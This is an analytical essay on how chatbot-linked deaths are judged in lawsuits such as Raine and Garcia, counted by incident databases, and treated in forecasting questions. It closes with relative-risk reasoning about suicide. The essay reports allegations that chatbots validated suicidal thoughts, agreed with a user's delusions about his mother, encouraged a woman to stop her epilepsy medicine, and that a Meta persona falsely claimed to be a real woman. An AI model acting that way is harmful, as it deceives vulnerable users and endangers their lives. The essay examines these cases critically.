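- ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI designed it to, by validating whatever Adam expressed. Jay Edelson, their lawyer, has said that Adam used it in the very way it was programmed to act.
- OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and did nothing to stop it.
- OpenAI's executives knew that features encouraging emotional attachment would endanger vulnerable users, and released them anyway.

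The evidence that OpenAI foresaw these conversations seems strong, but it doesn't establish that the company foresaw a death. The flags don't settle this, because software produced them and a court would have to decide whether they count as the company's knowledge. OpenAI stresses Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts to argue that ChatGPT was not responsible, but that history also made his death easier to foresee once he had told ChatGPT about it.

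The Superior Court of California's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, before OpenAI's defences had received an early test. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

### What the *Garcia* order decided

Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, barely addressed whether the user's own act breaks the legal chain. The defendants argued mainly that free-speech law protected the app's output and that the app was not a product. Conway was not persuaded at that stage and let the negligence, product liability and wrongful-death claims proceed. She held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app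 had created a foreseeable risk of harm.

For the purposes of the motion, Conway accepted as true Garcia's claim that building Character.AI's language model into the app made it defective and caused Sewell's death. On the failure to warn, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. The law professor Eric Goldman goes through the order claim by claim in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and mentions no ruling on proximate cause. The finding of a duty doesn't settle that question, since a court can accept that an app endangers its users and still treat a particular suicide as a superseding cause. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*), and the parties settled before any trial.

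Whether Character.AI is a product matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. Goldman calls that distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. A family has to prove causation either way, but the classification can affect whether they have to link the death to a missing age check or to a character's words.

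A free-speech defence could succeed even if the words caused the death. Character Technologies' lawyer compared Garcia's suit to failed suits over music and films, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). In *Carter*, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected a free-speech defence because the words were part of the crime, but the suits against chatbot companies are civil.

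### What a defence verdict would mean

If the family lost the Raine case, that would not show that AI played no part in Adam's death. A jury could find that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly and that this carelessness was a substantial factor in his death, but still decide for OpenAI because it found that his suicide was a superseding cause. Headlines might then report that the jury had cleared ChatGPT, although the same jurors had decided that it helped bring about his death. A judge who followed *Nally* could also end the negligence claim before trial by ruling that OpenAI had no duty to prevent the suicide, in which case no jury would consider that claim.

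## How such deaths are counted in incident databases and forecasts

A count that included only deaths attributed to a chatbot by a court verdict would so far be zero. Incident databases list deaths without waiting for verdicts, and people on forecasting sites bet on how many such deaths there will be. Both the databases and the forecasts depend on a written rule about which deaths to include.

### The wording of the rules

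The AI Incident Database uses a but-for test to decide what counts as an incident, although the wording of its rule seems the loosest. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated". To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the sole or main cause.

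The word "alleged" makes the rule broad. The editors apply the test to events as their sources describe them and don't investigate the deaths themselves. The judge in the Setzer case treated Megan Garcia's allegations in much the same way. The Belgian widow's statement that her husband would still be alive without Eliza easily meets the test.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a stricter framework. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) count a harm only if it is "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system through "a clear chain of events" and would not have occurred without that behaviour. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can often trace such a chain from the sensors to the brakes. In a suicide, part of the chain is how the person interpreted the chatbot's words, which chat logs don't record.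 A researcher who applied the framework strictly might leave out the deaths of the Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase in its definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also applies a but-for test, even to indirect causes. The harm "in its concrete form" must be harm that would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. One of its examples of an indirect cause is a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm that results from a user's wrong and unexpected use, but not from reasonably foreseeable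 misuse, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would matter here as well.

The EU rule is unlikely to produce a count of chatbot deaths soon. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a company to report an incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so the company, which has the most reason to deny a link, is the first to judge whether one exists. The article also covers only high-risk systems, which do not ordinarily include general chatbots. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) says the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the draft guidance does not cover.

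### Three deaths in the records

The AI Incident Database includes all three central deaths. *Incident 505* covers the Belgian man and has seven news reports, *Incident 826* covers Sewell Setzer and has 38, and *Incident 1192* (2025) covers Adam Raine and has eight. Editors add later articles and lawsuits to the existing record, so the 53 reports count as three incidents.

The titles and descriptions often use "reportedly" and "allegedly", but sometimes attach them to the wrong claim. In the Belgian record, "reportedly" applies to the suicide, which nobody disputes, while the description presents Eliza's encouragement as fact. Each record also has a machine-generated label that lists "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause. Anyone sorting the database by that label would find three deaths listed as caused mainly by AI, although the editors' own test doesn't require a main cause.

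The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically, and software writes the reasons for each classification. In the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), the reasons state that the death "directly resulted" from the conversations and, in the next sentence, that the use of AI "indirectly led" to it. The monitor also has several records for the same death:

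- Sewell Setzer's is in the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), the OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) and apparently, without his name, the OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026).
- Adam Raine's is in the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) and the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026).
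- Both are in the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025).

That makes seven records for two deaths. Anyone who used the monitor's total as a death toll would be counting news cycles.

The software also classifies reports of the same denial inconsistently. When OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, newspapers around the world covered the court filing. The OECD monitor classed most of those articles as evidence of an "AI Incident", but it classed a Japanese agency's story as "Complementary Information" because the story did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the harm. The other articles did not establish this either. The same record also includes an article about Christmas advertising.

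People make fewer of these mistakes, but they can still count a death twice. The AI Incident Database has a separate record about chatbots that pose as therapists, and it draws partly on Setzer's case.

### Six deaths under four rules

Three further deaths show how much the choice of rule matters, because none of them is a chatbot user's suicide.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, who never took part in the ChatGPT conversations that her family blames. ChatGPT had allegedly agreed with his delusions about her, including that she had tried to drug him through the air vents of his car.

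Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, died in March 2025 after a fall in New Jersey. He had been hurrying to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. In their romantic chats, it had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. He had been having episodes of confusion, and his family had tried to stop him from going.

A 31-year-old woman in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They say that she felt her medicine slowed her thinking, and that ChatGPT encouraged her to take less and drew up a plan for reducing her dose to zero.

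The table shows the results of applying four rules to these deaths and the three central ones. The published messages are assumed to be accurate, and each chatbot is compared with a safer version of itself, not with a world without chatbots. Here, "contributing" has its weaker meaning, that the chatbot's replies made the death more likely.

| Death | Publicly linked | Contributing | But-for | Found by a court |
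|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Yes | Likely | Can't tell | No |
| Sewell Setzer | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell | No |
| Adam Raine | Yes | Likely | Can't tell | No |
| Suzanne Adams | Yes | Likely | Can't tell | No |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Yes | Likely | Likely | No |
| Seattle woman | Yes | Likely | Can't tell | No |
| **Yes or likely** | **6** | **5** | **1** | **0** |

The same six deaths therefore give a total of six, five, one or none. The but-for total is the least certain, and could rise from one to six if better evidence settled every open case in the families' favour. Relatives are often certain that ChatGPT made the difference. CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* quotes Adam's father telling the *Today* programme, "He would be here but for ChatGPT". He may be right, but the logs can't establish that. Soelberg might have attacked his mother even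 if ChatGPT had not agreed with him. The Seattle woman already wanted a lower dose and might have reduced it on her own, and people who take their epilepsy medicine can also have fatal seizures.

Wongbandue is the exception because his case requires so little guesswork about his state of mind. If the persona had told him it wasn't real, he would almost certainly not have been running for that train. Yet people would probably be most reluctant to call his death a killing by AI, since he could have fallen in the same way while going to see a real friend. A but-for rule selects the deaths in which the alternative is easiest to imagine, rather than those in which a chatbot behaved worst.

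### When to count broadly

The best argument for a broad rule is that it gives early warning. The European Commission lists this first among the purposes of incident reporting, since regulators need to notice a harmful pattern before anyone has proved it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that reports can reveal new risks and help companies stop a harm from recurring. Courts are too slow to give that warning. Sewell Setzer's mother settled her suit nearly two years after his death, and it ended without a finding.

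Drug safety offers a precedent. In April 2021, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. Nobody had proved that the vaccine caused the disorder, but the reports were unusual enough to justify an investigation, and later research confirmed the link. The same reporting system contains thousands of reports of deaths that merely followed a vaccination, and campaigners have presented their total as the number of people the vaccines killed.

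Totals from AI incident databases can be misused in the same way. Atherton and McGregor warn that spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented, and that a count of incidents can't serve as a safety rate without knowing how many people used the system. Setzer's record has more than five times as many reports as the Belgian man's, but this difference reflects press coverage, not causation. Broad inclusion rules also make totals hard to compare. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and a rival catalogue both showed a steep rise in incidents but differed substantially in their totals, probably because they defined and collected harms differently.

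A strict rule reduces these problems but would have missed most of the warning signs. It makes sense to use a broad rule for the list and a strict one for any published total, and to label each death with the kind of causation the evidence supports. Engineers could then search all six rows of the table for dangerous replies, but journalists could not honestly cite it as showing that AI killed six people.

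### What a forecast would count

Forecasting questions also need rules for which deaths count, written before the deaths happen. These rules are part of a question's *resolution criteria*, which decide how it is answered. In early 2026, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on such questions, gave a 73% chance of a yes to *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* The question's definition of loss of life includes suicide. Either an official report or an article from a major news organisation that "credibly reports such a finding" can settle it.

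The forecast concerns deaths "blamed" on AI, so the 73% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will cause 1,000 deaths. Newspapers could blame AI for deaths it didn't cause, and some deaths it did cause could go unattributed.

Other questions use different criteria. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* lists a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide as an example that would count. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* excludes deaths that result from human decisions when the AI "serves merely as a tool or assistant". Read literally, that could exclude every suicide, because suicide is itself a human decision. Courts once treated suicide as a superseding cause for much the same reason. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a question that requires the AI to malfunction. The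 Raines say ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI designed it to, which would be a reason not to count their son's death under such a rule.

Even a carefully worded question can depend on an odd detail. Someone asked how Manifold's *OpenAI memory-using chatbot causes fatal domestic dispute by EOY2026?* would treat a case about a mother and son that closely resembles the Adams case. The question's creator replied that the answer would be yes if the mother had tried to curb her son's use of the chatbot, but not if this was "simply escalating private delusion which resulted in tragedy". Whether Adams ever complained about ChatGPT has little to do with how much it contributed to her death.

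### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Databases and news reports can include only deaths that someone has noticed, whereas a population estimate starts with everyone who uses a chatbot. The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9.2 per 100,000. More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, there would be 92,000 such deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect at all. At the American rate, about 14 per 100,000, there would be 140,000. Many of these people would have used a chatbot in their last week, and some would have told it how they felt. Using a chatbot shortly before a suicide therefore doesn't by itself prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

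In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how common such conversations are, though people often mistake it for a measure of harm. It would be the same whether ChatGPT had made those people suicidal, had comforted them or had made no difference. Between 1 and 2% of American adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would receive many such messages however it replied.

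To measure an effect, researchers need the *relative risk* (RR), the rate of suicide among users divided by the rate among comparable people who don't use chatbots. If the RR is above 1 and the comparison is fair, the share of users' suicides that would not have happened without the chatbot is

(RR − 1) / RR.

If the relative risk (RR) is 1.2, there are 120 suicides among users for every 100 that would have happened anyway. The 20 extra deaths are a sixth of the total, so the probability that chatbot use caused a given user's death is about 17%, if we know nothing else about him. With an RR of 2, the probability is 50%. A civil plaintiff has to show that his claim is more likely than not to be true, so some American courts have looked for an RR above 2 in cases about toxic substances.

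Even an RR of 1.02 would mean about 1,800 extra suicides a year among a billion users, enough to pass Manifold's threshold of 1,000 every year. The formula would put the chance that the chatbot was responsible for any one death at only 2%, and nobody could tell the 1,800 extra deaths from the other 92,000.

The formula counts extra deaths and can miss deaths that were only hastened, a flaw the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in 1988. If 100 people who would all have died by suicide in December instead do so in March because of conversations with a chatbot, the year's total is still 100. The RR for the year is therefore 1, and the formula gives a probability of zero. Yet the chatbot was a but-for cause of all 100 deaths, because without the conversations none would have happened in March.

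No one appears to have published an estimate of the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users. A fair comparison group would be hard to find because people who are already suicidal may be more likely to turn to chatbots. An average for all users could also hide a large risk to those who confide in a chatbot for months, because it would include people who only want a recipe. There would be enough deaths to study, since at the worldwide rate about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have died by suicide each week. If OpenAI matched its accounts to death records, researchers could check whether the number of suicides among users changed when the company altered its rules on suicide or replaced one model with another.

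### Lives saved

Chatbots may also prevent some suicides, and an RR combines both effects. If they caused 5,000 deaths a year and prevented 5,000, the RR would be 1 and the net toll zero, despite the 5,000 deaths they caused. Airbags have killed nearly 300 people in the United States, many of them children, while saving tens of thousands. A regulator deciding whether to require airbags needs the net figure, but an engineer trying to make them safer needs the gross figure, as does anyone asking how many people they have killed.

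Incident databases can produce only gross counts, because a prevented suicide leaves no death record, lawsuit or news report. Evidence that chatbots prevent suicides comes mostly from users' own accounts. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is encouraging, but the students had chosen to use Replika and there was no comparison group. Each of the thirty was also claiming that the outcome would have been different without the chatbot, as the Belgian widow did about her husband's death. Anyone who accepts their claims without other evidence when calculating a net count should be equally willing to accept hers.
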